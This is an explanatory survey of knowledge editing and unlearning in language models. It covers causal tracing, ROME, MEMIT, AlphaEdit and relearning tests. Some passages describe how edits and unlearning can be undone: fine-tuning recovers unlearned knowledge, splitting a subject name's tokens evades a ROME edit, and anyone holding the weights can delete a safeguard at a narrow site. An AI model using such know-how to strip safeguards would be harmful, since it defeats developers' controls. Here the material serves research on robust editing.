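# Do narrow layer bottlenecks make targeted editing and unlearning more reliable?

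## What a layer bottleneck is and what a reliable edit would be

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. During training it learns facts, skills and habits of behaviour, and its developers may later want to change one of them, for example to correct an outdated fact or remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining on filtered data is rarely practical at the size of current models, so researchers have developed methods that work on the trained model. Knowledge editing changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question without changing its other answers. Unlearning changes the weights to remove chosen knowledge or abilities. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

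A method's site is the part of the model it acts on. A bottleneck is a narrow site that a computation must pass through, with no other route that can do the same work. Some computations seem to run through very few sites. If a fact reaches the output only through one or two layers, changing those layers should change the fact, and inspecting them should show whether the change worked. Whether language models contain bottlenecks is a separate question from whether acting on them gives a more dependable change, and a yes to one does not settle the other.

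### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

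An attention head moves information by reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. The heads within a layer work in parallel, and each adds its result separately. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", heads can carry what the model has gathered about the Colosseum to the last word, where it has to produce the answer.

MLP layers, the feed-forward part of each block, work on one position at a time. They hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that one can read them as a store of keys and values:

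$$FF(x) = f(x K^{\top})\, V$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector. Each row of $K$ is a key that matches some pattern in the text, $f$ is a simple function that typically sets negative matches to zero, and each row of $V$ is a value that the layer adds to the stream in proportion to how well its key matched. Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for each of the 160 keys they examined in a 16-layer model. But the same experiments count against the simple idea that each fact is stored in one place. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least about 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value in it.

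The numbers in $K$ and $V$ are weights, which are set during training and stay the same whatever the model reads. The vectors in the stream and the outputs of the heads are activations, which the model computes afresh for every text. An edit to the weights therefore persists across runs and is included in every copy of the edited model, whereas a change to an activation affects only one run and has to be reapplied in the next.

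Layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, so what layer 5 writes stays available to layer 30 unless something in between deletes it. By default, that information can bypass the heads and MLP of layer 12. Everything must still pass through the whole stream at each layer, and Elhage and colleagues use the word "bottleneck" in this wide sense. Halfway up a 50-layer model, for example, there are roughly a hundred times as many neurons below that point as the stream has dimensions. But a site that carries everything doesn't help someone who wants to change one thing, so the relevant bottlenecks for targeted editing are narrow ones, such as a handful of heads, one MLP layer or a single direction in the stream.

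### Three tests for a bottleneck

A bottleneck has to pass three tests. Restoring the site must be enough to bring the behaviour back, and removing it must be enough to stop the behaviour. There must also be no bypass, meaning a route by which the knowledge or behaviour still reaches the output after the site has changed.

The usual tool for the restoring and removing tests is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the Colosseum example. In the restoring test, a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Louvre is in" while overwriting the activations at one site with the saved ones. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that site's contents were sufficient to restore the Rome answer. Causal tracing is a variant that restores activations in a run on a deliberately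 noised prompt. In the removing test, the researcher puts the Louvre activations into the Colosseum run and sees whether Rome disappears. Ablation is a cruder way to do the removing test because it switches the site off, usually by setting it to zero, which also destroys any other information there.

Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. Passing tests for both on one set of prompts does not rule out a bypass, because a route that is inactive on those prompts may carry the answer on others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes strong evidence as a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

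### A fact with two paths

A made-up example shows why the tests can give different results. Suppose a model gives a certain answer when the total support for it exceeds 4, and a different answer otherwise. Path A contributes 7 and path B contributes 5, but in a corrupted run neither contributes anything. In a second model, path A contributes all 12.

| Intervention | A gives 7, B gives 5 | A gives all 12 |
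|---|---|---|
| None | 12: usual answer | 12: usual answer |
| Restore A alone in a corrupted run | 7: answer returns | 12: answer returns |
| Delete A | 5: answer survives | 0: answer gone |
| Write −9 onto A | 3: answer flips | 3: answer flips |

Only deletion distinguishes the two models. In the two-path model, restoring path A and editing it can both succeed even though there is no bottleneck. The −9 would work equally well on path B, or at a point after both paths have joined, so its success does not show where the support came from. The edit may also fail when the question is worded differently. If the new wording reaches the fact through B and never triggers the −9 on A, support is 5 and the old answer returns.

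If the threshold is raised to 10, neither path is enough alone, so restoring A does nothing, but deleting A stops the answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the earlier arrangement an OR gate and this one an AND gate. It adds an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own share, so removing any input changes the output. The paper proves that corrupting parts of a clean run recovers AND gates completely but misses all or part of an OR gate, and that restoring parts of a corrupted run does the opposite. Most circuit-search methods only corrupt parts of a clean run, so they tend to miss the spare paths that would defeat an edit. In GPT-2 small, on a task that requires picking the right name out of two, removing one input of an OR gate hardly changed the output, and the inputs to such a gate almost always did the same job.

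The toy model also leaves out backup heads, which are attention heads that do little until another head fails and then take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, deleting A would raise B from 5 to almost 10.

Facts in ordinary language models look more like the two-path case. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested 2,000 factual prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. At the position of the name, the experiment fed most layers activations from a run about someone else, such as Bill Gates. It then searched for a set of layers that still produced "German" but failed if any layer was removed. These sets usually ended early, on average around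 layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. When the search could go deeper, it found another set that worked for 80.1 per cent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen, ending around layers 14 and 18. The search was greedy, so it probably undercounts these alternatives.

It is unclear whether the models use these deeper routes in normal operation or the routes are leftovers of training that only the intervention activates. This is a serious gap in a claim about how models recall facts, but it matters less for a claim about bypasses, because an odd prompt or further training might activate a dormant route that can carry the fact.

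Recall can also depend on a single path, at least where the architecture favours it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studies a model with an addressable memory divided into experts, in which a single expert dominates the recall of each fact. Suppressing that expert at every step cut recall to 0.169 on average over five training runs, while suppressing a wrong expert left it at 1.000. Suppressing the right expert only at the first step did much less damage (recall between 0.380 and 0.939), because the model has another chance to retrieve the fact when it reads the memory again later.

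### Three senses of localization

Localization, the search for the parts of a model that hold or carry something, such as a piece of knowledge, can mean three things. Representational localization means that the knowledge can be read from a few units, for example with a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Causal localization means that intervening on a few units changes the behaviour. Editable localization means that changing only a small region of the weights can alter the knowledge with acceptable side effects.

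Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. A probe shows that information is available at a site, but the model may never use it there. A causal test tracks activations on chosen prompts, while an edit changes weights that act on every prompt. A successful edit shows that a region can override an answer, as the −9 does, but not that the answer came from that region.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examines earlier work that used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, then made the model more truthful by shifting those heads' activations. Wang and Veitch first applied the same method to random sets of 16 heads, and the chosen heads clearly did better. They then replaced the standard shift with the best edit they could find for each set. Random heads now often did as well as the chosen ones, and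 both came close to the result of fine-tuning without any restriction to particular heads. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, 5 were enough on their own, and none of the 5 stood out in the probe results. The chosen heads still scored slightly higher on multiple-choice questions, so the probe may have picked up something real, but controlling what the model writes did not require editing those heads.

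The gap is similar for stored facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing results barely predict which layer is best to edit. The relation may depend on the model, since *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of .98 in one model and .33 in another.

### Five measures of a reliable change

If a successful edit proves so little about its site, the change itself needs a wider examination. Five measures cover most of what can go wrong:

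1. success on the prompt that the change targets
2. spread to rewordings of that prompt
3. no damage elsewhere
4. survival under other ways of asking
5. survival under relearning

The editing literature has traditionally stopped after three, under the names reliability, generalisation and locality, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes. Hase and colleagues give exact versions. Let $p$ be the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p^*$ the probability after it. The rewrite score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

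$$\frac{p^* - p}{1 - p}$$

An edit that lifts the new answer from 0.02 to 0.99 scores about 0.99. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts that keep the subject's name exactly as it was. The neighbourhood score looks at a similar subject that ought not to change, such as Marseille when the edit concerns Paris:

$$1 - \frac{|p^* - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}$$

The score equals 1 if nothing changed. If the new answer's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12 for Marseille, the score is about 0.90. The corresponding measures in unlearning are accuracy on a forget set, the data whose content the model should lose, and on a retain set, where performance should stay the same.

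A paraphrase that keeps the subject's name is a mild test of an edit. Other tests use a new question format, another language, or a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point to earlier cases in which supposedly forgotten knowledge came back when only the format changed. In their own experiments, they unlearn from plain text and test with multiple-choice questions, so that a model cannot pass by forgetting a format.

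Relearning is the hardest of the five. A relearning test fine-tunes the model after unlearning and checks whether the knowledge returns. Fine-tuning could itself teach the facts again, so Deeb and Roger use facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four-fifths (628 questions) and test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). The retraining contains no hint of the tested answers, so any that the model recovers must have remained in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy with each of three unlearning methods. In the terms of the toy example, unlearning had written a −9 over many facts at once, and retraining on some of them taught the model to stop applying it to the rest.

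Another version of the test retrains the model on the forgotten facts and measures how quickly they return. That speed has to be compared with how quickly a model learns facts it never knew, since it will learn those too when shown them. Zhou (2026) makes this comparison in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. A small model learned invented facts, or saw the same names and answers without the link between them, and then trained on other material until it had partly forgotten. It relearned the facts it had once known faster than it learned the matched ones it had never known, and with about 18 per cent fewer updates than entirely new facts needed. The study tested ordinary forgetting rather than unlearning, but without a never-learned control, an advantage of that size would be easy to miss or to see where none exists.

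According to *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, harmless fine-tuning on loosely related text can accidentally undo unlearning, so relearning doesn't require an attacker. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes part of the effect to the form of the text. Training on questions with the same sentence pattern but different names brought forgotten answers back, whereas training on text about the same names in a different format did not.

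### Precision or a single point of failure

There are two opposing views of how a narrow site would affect these measures. The hopeful view is that a change at a true bottleneck would reach every rewording and every other way of asking, because they all pass through the same place. The change would also disturb little else, and an auditor would have to check only a small part of the model instead of billions of weights. In the one-path model, deleting path A leaves a support of 0 because there is no path B.

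The opposing view is that a narrow site is a single point of failure. Anyone with the weights can find the site with the same published methods and change it too. If the developer only added −9 there, removing that term restores the full 12. Even a real deletion lasts only until further training builds a new route, and a residual stream always leaves room for one. If the site carries a safeguard, a single deletion removes that safeguard.

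An edit's reliability depends largely on whether it deletes the knowledge or masks it, and on who can access the weights. If anyone can download the model, the edit must survive relearning, in which someone fine-tunes the model to recover the knowledge. If people can use the model only through a company's servers, the main danger is that they might still get the knowledge by asking in other ways. If the company later fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose, that may also restore the knowledge.

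## Rewriting single facts in the middle layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues traced the recall of facts to a band of middle layers, then changed individual facts by rewriting a single weight matrix there. This work is the main source of the hope that a narrow site could make edits reliable.

### Causal tracing

Most of the experiments used GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each fact, causal tracing runs the model three times:

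1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers save every activation. The expected answer is Seattle.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of these vectors, so the model loses much of the information about the subject and Seattle becomes less likely.
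3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. Everything after that point is computed as usual.

Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ in the run that restores activation $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are

$$TE = P - P_*, \qquad IE(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

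Suppose the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.30 to 0.08, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.20. The total effect is then 0.22 and the indirect effect is 0.12, so restoring that activation recovers a little over half of the lost probability.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream helped most in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model is about to produce the answer there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring the stream at that token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the drop.

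Meng and colleagues then separated the contributions of the MLP layers and the attention heads. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention only 1.6. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single MLP output had a negligible effect. The site was therefore confined to one token but spread over about ten layers. The 8.7 points at layer 15 don't contradict this, since the stream at that layer already contains everything that earlier layers added.

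Another experiment restored a state in the stream while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, but restoring states higher up kept most of its effect, presumably because those states already included the MLP layers' contribution. Blocking attention in the same way did not produce this pattern. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, gave similar traces. There were exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token for recalling the manufacturer was "Windows", not "Player".

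From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer reads the subject and adds remembered properties to the stream, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an editor could pick any one of these layers and write there. But this arrangement is almost the opposite of a bottleneck, because a fact that several layers can hold may well be present in more than one.

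### ROME's update

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It also views an MLP layer as a store of keys and values, but treats the whole vector of neuron activations as one key $k$ instead of assigning a key to each neuron, as Geva and colleagues did. The layer's second weight matrix $W$ turns this key into a value $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. A single matrix can hold many key-value pairs if the keys differ enough.

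ROME first needs a key for the subject. It takes the layer's activations at the last token of the name, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name, and calls the result $k_*$. Next it searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, say Paris. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that it still describes a tower. Finally, ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible:

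$$\min_{\hat{W}} \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values already in the layer. The derivation assumes that training found the best fit to them, which means that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. Adding the constraint introduces one extra term, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

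Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, gives the update. The requirement that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, which is what "rank one" means. Applying it to some other key $k$ shows the side effects:

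$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Every key receives the same change, scaled by its similarity to the edited key.

The matrix $C$, the (uncentred) covariance of the keys, determines which keys count as similar. ROME estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text because nobody can list all the keys in a model. The inverse of $C$ gives little weight to features that many keys share. Suppose the edited key is $(1,1)$, where the first feature is common to all landmarks and the second is unique to this one, and another landmark has the key $(1,0)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the other landmark receives half the change. If $C$ is diagonal and its first entry is 100 times its second, the other landmark receives about 1 per cent.

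### An edit in two dimensions

The covariance cannot remove all leakage. Take a layer in which $W$ and $C$ are both the identity, so that each key retrieves itself, and rewrite the key $(1,0)$ to the value $(0,1)$. The difference between the new and old values is $(-1,1)$, and the update gives

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

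| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a similar subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit succeeds and leaves the unrelated subject unchanged, but it also applies 60 per cent of the change to the similar subject. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to keep subjects apart. Still, if an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, other Seattle landmarks are the most likely to be misplaced too.

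### Results on single edits

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to measure this kind of leakage. It contains 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability, each with two rewordings and ten prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer should remain. The test is fairly lenient because an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. A model so damaged that it ranks the two answers at random scores about 50 on every measure.

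On GPT-2 XL, ROME's main advantage over ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was that it did less damage to facts about similar subjects. Before editing, the model answered correctly about these subjects in 78.1 per cent of cases. This fell to 75.4 per cent after ROME and to 40.4 per cent after fine-tuning. Both methods succeeded on 100.0 per cent of the edited prompts, and ROME did somewhat better on rewordings (96.4 per cent, compared with 87.9 for fine-tuning).

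Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and success on rewordings peaked at layer 18, close to the traced region. This agreement made the account persuasive, although Hase and colleagues later cast doubt on it. A ROME edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" also does not change the reverse statement, because that statement starts from Seattle and so uses a different key.

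### MEMIT and the move to several layers

ROME was a research tool for editing one fact at a time, and its results on GPT-J began to worsen at about 32 successive edits. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) changed two parts of ROME's method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*.

The first change was to solve for all the new facts at once. Let $K_1$ hold their keys and $R$ the differences between the values wanted and the values that the layer currently returns. The update is

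$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the covariance of the old keys, multiplied by a factor that sets how much the old facts count. ROME insists on an exact match for the new fact. MEMIT accepts small errors on new facts where this spares old ones, and it takes account of the similarities among the new keys, so that one edit does not simply overwrite another.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it calculates what the stream should contain after layer 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing difference, layer 4 a fifth of what then remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each matrix changes less than if it made the whole edit alone, and earlier research had found that smaller weight changes leave a model more robust. The table compares MEMIT's results on GPT-J with ROME's.

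| GPT-J on CounterFact | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, single edits | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| ROME, 10,000 edits in succession | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

After 10,000 edits with ROME, the model chose between the old and new answers no better than chance. MEMIT kept nearly all of its edits, but the model scored about ten points lower on similar subjects. MEMIT made editing practical at scale by editing a wider site than ROME, with six matrices instead of one.

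### Damage from successive edits

MEMIT's result depends on having all 10,000 facts at the start, but facts change one after another, and the number of changes can be large. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than 500,000 question-answer pairs built from real changes to Wikidata.

Damage from successive edits tends to come in two phases, according to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). At first the model slowly loses earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly stops producing coherent text and can't be edited any more. The second phase can come early. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), an evaluation of medical edits, 50 edits with MEMIT cut a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 60.7 to about 25, which is what guessing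 would achieve with four options per question.

AlphaEdit is the best-known attempt to prevent this. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component, known as their null space. A matrix $P$ then projects every update onto those directions. Since $PK_0$ is close to zero,

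$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

and the layer returns nearly the same values for the protected facts as before. The method also penalises changes to earlier edits. The protection is approximate because the directions are rarely exactly empty, so AlphaEdit has to use a cut-off.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose an editor wants to protect the similar subject, $(0.6,0.8)$. The only direction perpendicular to it is $(0.8,-0.6)$. Leaving out the penalty terms, an edit along that direction still sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and leaves the similar subject where it was. But it moves the unrelated subject, which ROME left alone, from $(0,1)$ to $(0.75,0.25)$. The constraint protects the facts in the sample but can shift the disturbance to facts outside it.

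After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 on the edited prompts and 94.2 on rewordings, while MEMIT scored about 65 on each. For similar subjects, AlphaEdit scored 67.9 and MEMIT 51.6, but the score before editing was 89.5, so AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee evidently did not cover many of these subjects.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these editing scores and then continued editing. By 5,000 edits, success on the edited prompts had fallen to between 48 and 49 per cent in all four models tested, which is again about chance. GPT-J was back at 97.8 per cent after 10,000 edits, and nobody has explained why. In Llama 3 8B, the MMLU score fell from around 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Although the edits were meant only to update facts, they also damaged a safeguard, because the model became worse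 at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

In the same study, AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 3B but failed on Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 3.8B. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which may invalidate the assumption that a change to the weights produces a proportional change in the stream. This is only a possible explanation, but it suggests that a method tuned to one site in one architecture may not transfer to another architecture.

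### Why the damage accumulates

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time, and both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000. The same number of edits in a single batch did not break the model. They also give upper limits on how far the weights can grow after $t$ edits. The limit grows in proportion to $t$ if each edit ignores the ones before it, grows with the logarithm of $t$ if the method takes earlier keys into account, and stays constant for a batch solution.

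Liu and colleagues also derived a rule for successive edits that gives exactly the same weights as making them in one batch. It keeps a running total of the keys and measures each new change against the original weights. On Qwen3 8B, success on CounterFact was still 91.3 per cent after 10,000 single edits, and MMLU fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 between the first thousand edits and the last. This is strong evidence that editing the middle layers does not inevitably cause collapse. The rule is exact only when each layer has its own objective. MEMIT's layers don't, but the rule still worked well in practice.

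Although the edits were stable, they often failed to carry over to rewordings. Liu and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable one, which was true for just 49.0 per cent of rewordings after 10,000 edits. The figure was only 54.4 per cent after the first 1,000, so long sequences of edits explain little of this weakness.

Explanations differ on what the growing weights disrupt. According to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), repeated edits gradually distort the strongest directions in the weight matrices, which support general abilities. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, instead point to the weakest directions in the activations, where even a small change is large compared with the normal signal. These explanations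 could both be true, since one concerns weights and the other activations. In Ren and colleagues' data, larger relative changes were associated with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but there was no clear relation for AlphaEdit.

Other researchers have changed the procedure. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) identifies a normalisation step that several stable methods share. Removing this step causes immediate collapse, and when it is kept, early edits can make later ones more stable. Two other methods abandon the fixed site. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, argue that writing every fact into the same layers increases forgetting, and their method picks layers separately for each edit. *HiEdit* (2026) also chooses different layers for different facts, and in its examples, early and recent edits still work after 20,000 updates to Llama 3 8B. These results suggest that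 a narrow site fills up with use, which would make it a poor place to store a growing number of corrections.

### Edits in realistic use

Most of the scores above compare the probabilities of answers that the researchers supply. Having the model write its own answer is a harder test. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested single edits on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. On a set of question-answering edits, ROME's success fell from 0.955 under the usual scoring to 0.585 under conditions closer to real use, and MEMIT's fell from 0.929 to 0.552. Each edit was made on a fresh copy of the model, so accumulated damage from earlier edits cannot explain these drops.

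Results on newer models are uneven. *ALOE* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their CounterFact edits in long editing sequences on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but kept working on Qwen3 8B. On that model, ROME's edits carried over well to reworded prompts but heavily damaged other answers. AlphaEdit was the best of the older methods overall, though its ranking varied with the model.

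An edit should also change the facts that depend on it. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France and give its ticket price in euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for such consequences and found that the leading methods often failed to produce them. This is unsurprising for ROME, because it searches only for a value that yields one answer to one kind of question.

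Ren and colleagues measured the same weakness in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, using freely written answers and a second model as judge. After a sequence of edits with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to 46 per cent of the edited questions and 35 per cent of the rewordings. It scored 7.6 per cent on questions about implied facts, compared with 4.4 per cent before any editing. ROME scored 1 per cent on the edited questions and zero on everything else. A method that retrieves the new facts as text instead of changing the weights scored 90 per cent on both edited questions and rewordings, and 45.3 per cent on implied facts, but it takes longer to produce each answer.

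More diffuse training may also handle the implications of new facts better. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) teaches new facts through stories and multi-step questions. Over five successive batches, earlier edits faded only modestly, the model used the new facts in reasoning more often than with competing methods, and its MMLU score did not fall.

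Ren and colleagues found cases in which an edit made the reasoning model produce the right next word, but the model then returned to the old fact as it reasoned, or invented an explanation to reconcile the old fact with the new one. In these cases the edit changed the answer at one point in the text but left the old knowledge accessible. A simpler bypass is possible with ROME, which ties its edit to the last token of the subject's name, so splitting the name into different tokens can be enough to avoid the edit.

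## Does tracing a fact tell you where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues found that the strongest traces and the most successful edits were both in the middle layers, but only on average over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked individual facts and found almost no relation between how strong a fact's trace was at a layer and how well editing the fact there worked, so a layer can be a good place to write a new fact even if the model doesn't store the old one there.

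### Traces and edits compared fact by fact

The main experiment used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and about a tenth of the CounterFact dataset. Hase and colleagues kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly, since tracing can't locate a fact the model doesn't know. Many of the traces peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact and layer, they calculated the fraction of the lost probability that returned when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. This fraction is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, $IE/TE$. They then made the same ROME edit separately at nine layers, from layer 1 to layer 28, and recorded the rewrite score each time.

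Facts with a stronger trace at layer 6 were very slightly harder to edit at that layer. The correlation between trace strength and editing success was −0.13 there and close to zero at most other layers. If edits worked best where the model stores the fact, a stronger trace at layer 6 should have made a fact easier to edit there.

Hase and colleagues also used regression to compare the tracing effect with the choice of layer as predictors of success. They measured each prediction by $R^2$, the share of the variance in the scores that it accounts for:

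$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of an edit, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted score and $\bar{y}$ is the average of all scores. Suppose two edits at one layer score 0.9 and 1.0, and two at another layer score 0.1 and 0.2. Predicting each layer's average (0.95 or 0.15) is off by 0.05 for every edit and gives an $R^2$ of about 0.98. The remaining 0.02 comes from differences between facts edited at the same layer, which are what a trace ought to predict.

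In the real data, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in ROME's success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, so tracing accounted for about 0.1 of the 5.3 percentage points that the choice of layer left unexplained.

The 94.7 per cent is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from the contrast between layer 28 and the other eight. Nearly all edits to those eight layers succeeded, which also left little variation for tracing to explain. The paraphrase score is a fairer test because it varied more among edits to the same layer. The choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of its variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 per cent.

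Facts might also be spread across so many layers that editing any layer changes part of them. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers (at most three layers besides the peak reached half of the peak effect). For these facts, tracing added 0.2 points. Results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

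Noise in the traces of single facts may partly explain the null result. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring localization and editing, the trace for the Eiffel Tower's location peaked at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three different wordings. Such noise pulls any correlation towards zero, so the null result may understate the real connection between storage and editing. Even if it does, someone choosing a layer to edit still has to rely on the noisy trace.

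### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing adds noise to a name and then restores the right answer, while a ROME edit leaves the name intact and installs a wrong answer. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four variants of the editing task that are closer to tracing. They tested each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five. The table gives the most that the tracing effect added to $R^2$ with any of the four methods.

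| Task | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the usual task) | Give a chosen false answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer that the model gave when the name was noised | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the right answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Give the right answer even though the name is noised | 3.2 |

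Tracing hardly helped with Fact Erasure. This is the most surprising result, because location might seem essential for removing a fact even if it is unimportant for adding one. The relation between tracing results and editing success was no stronger when the five-layer methods edited exactly the same layers that tracing had restored.

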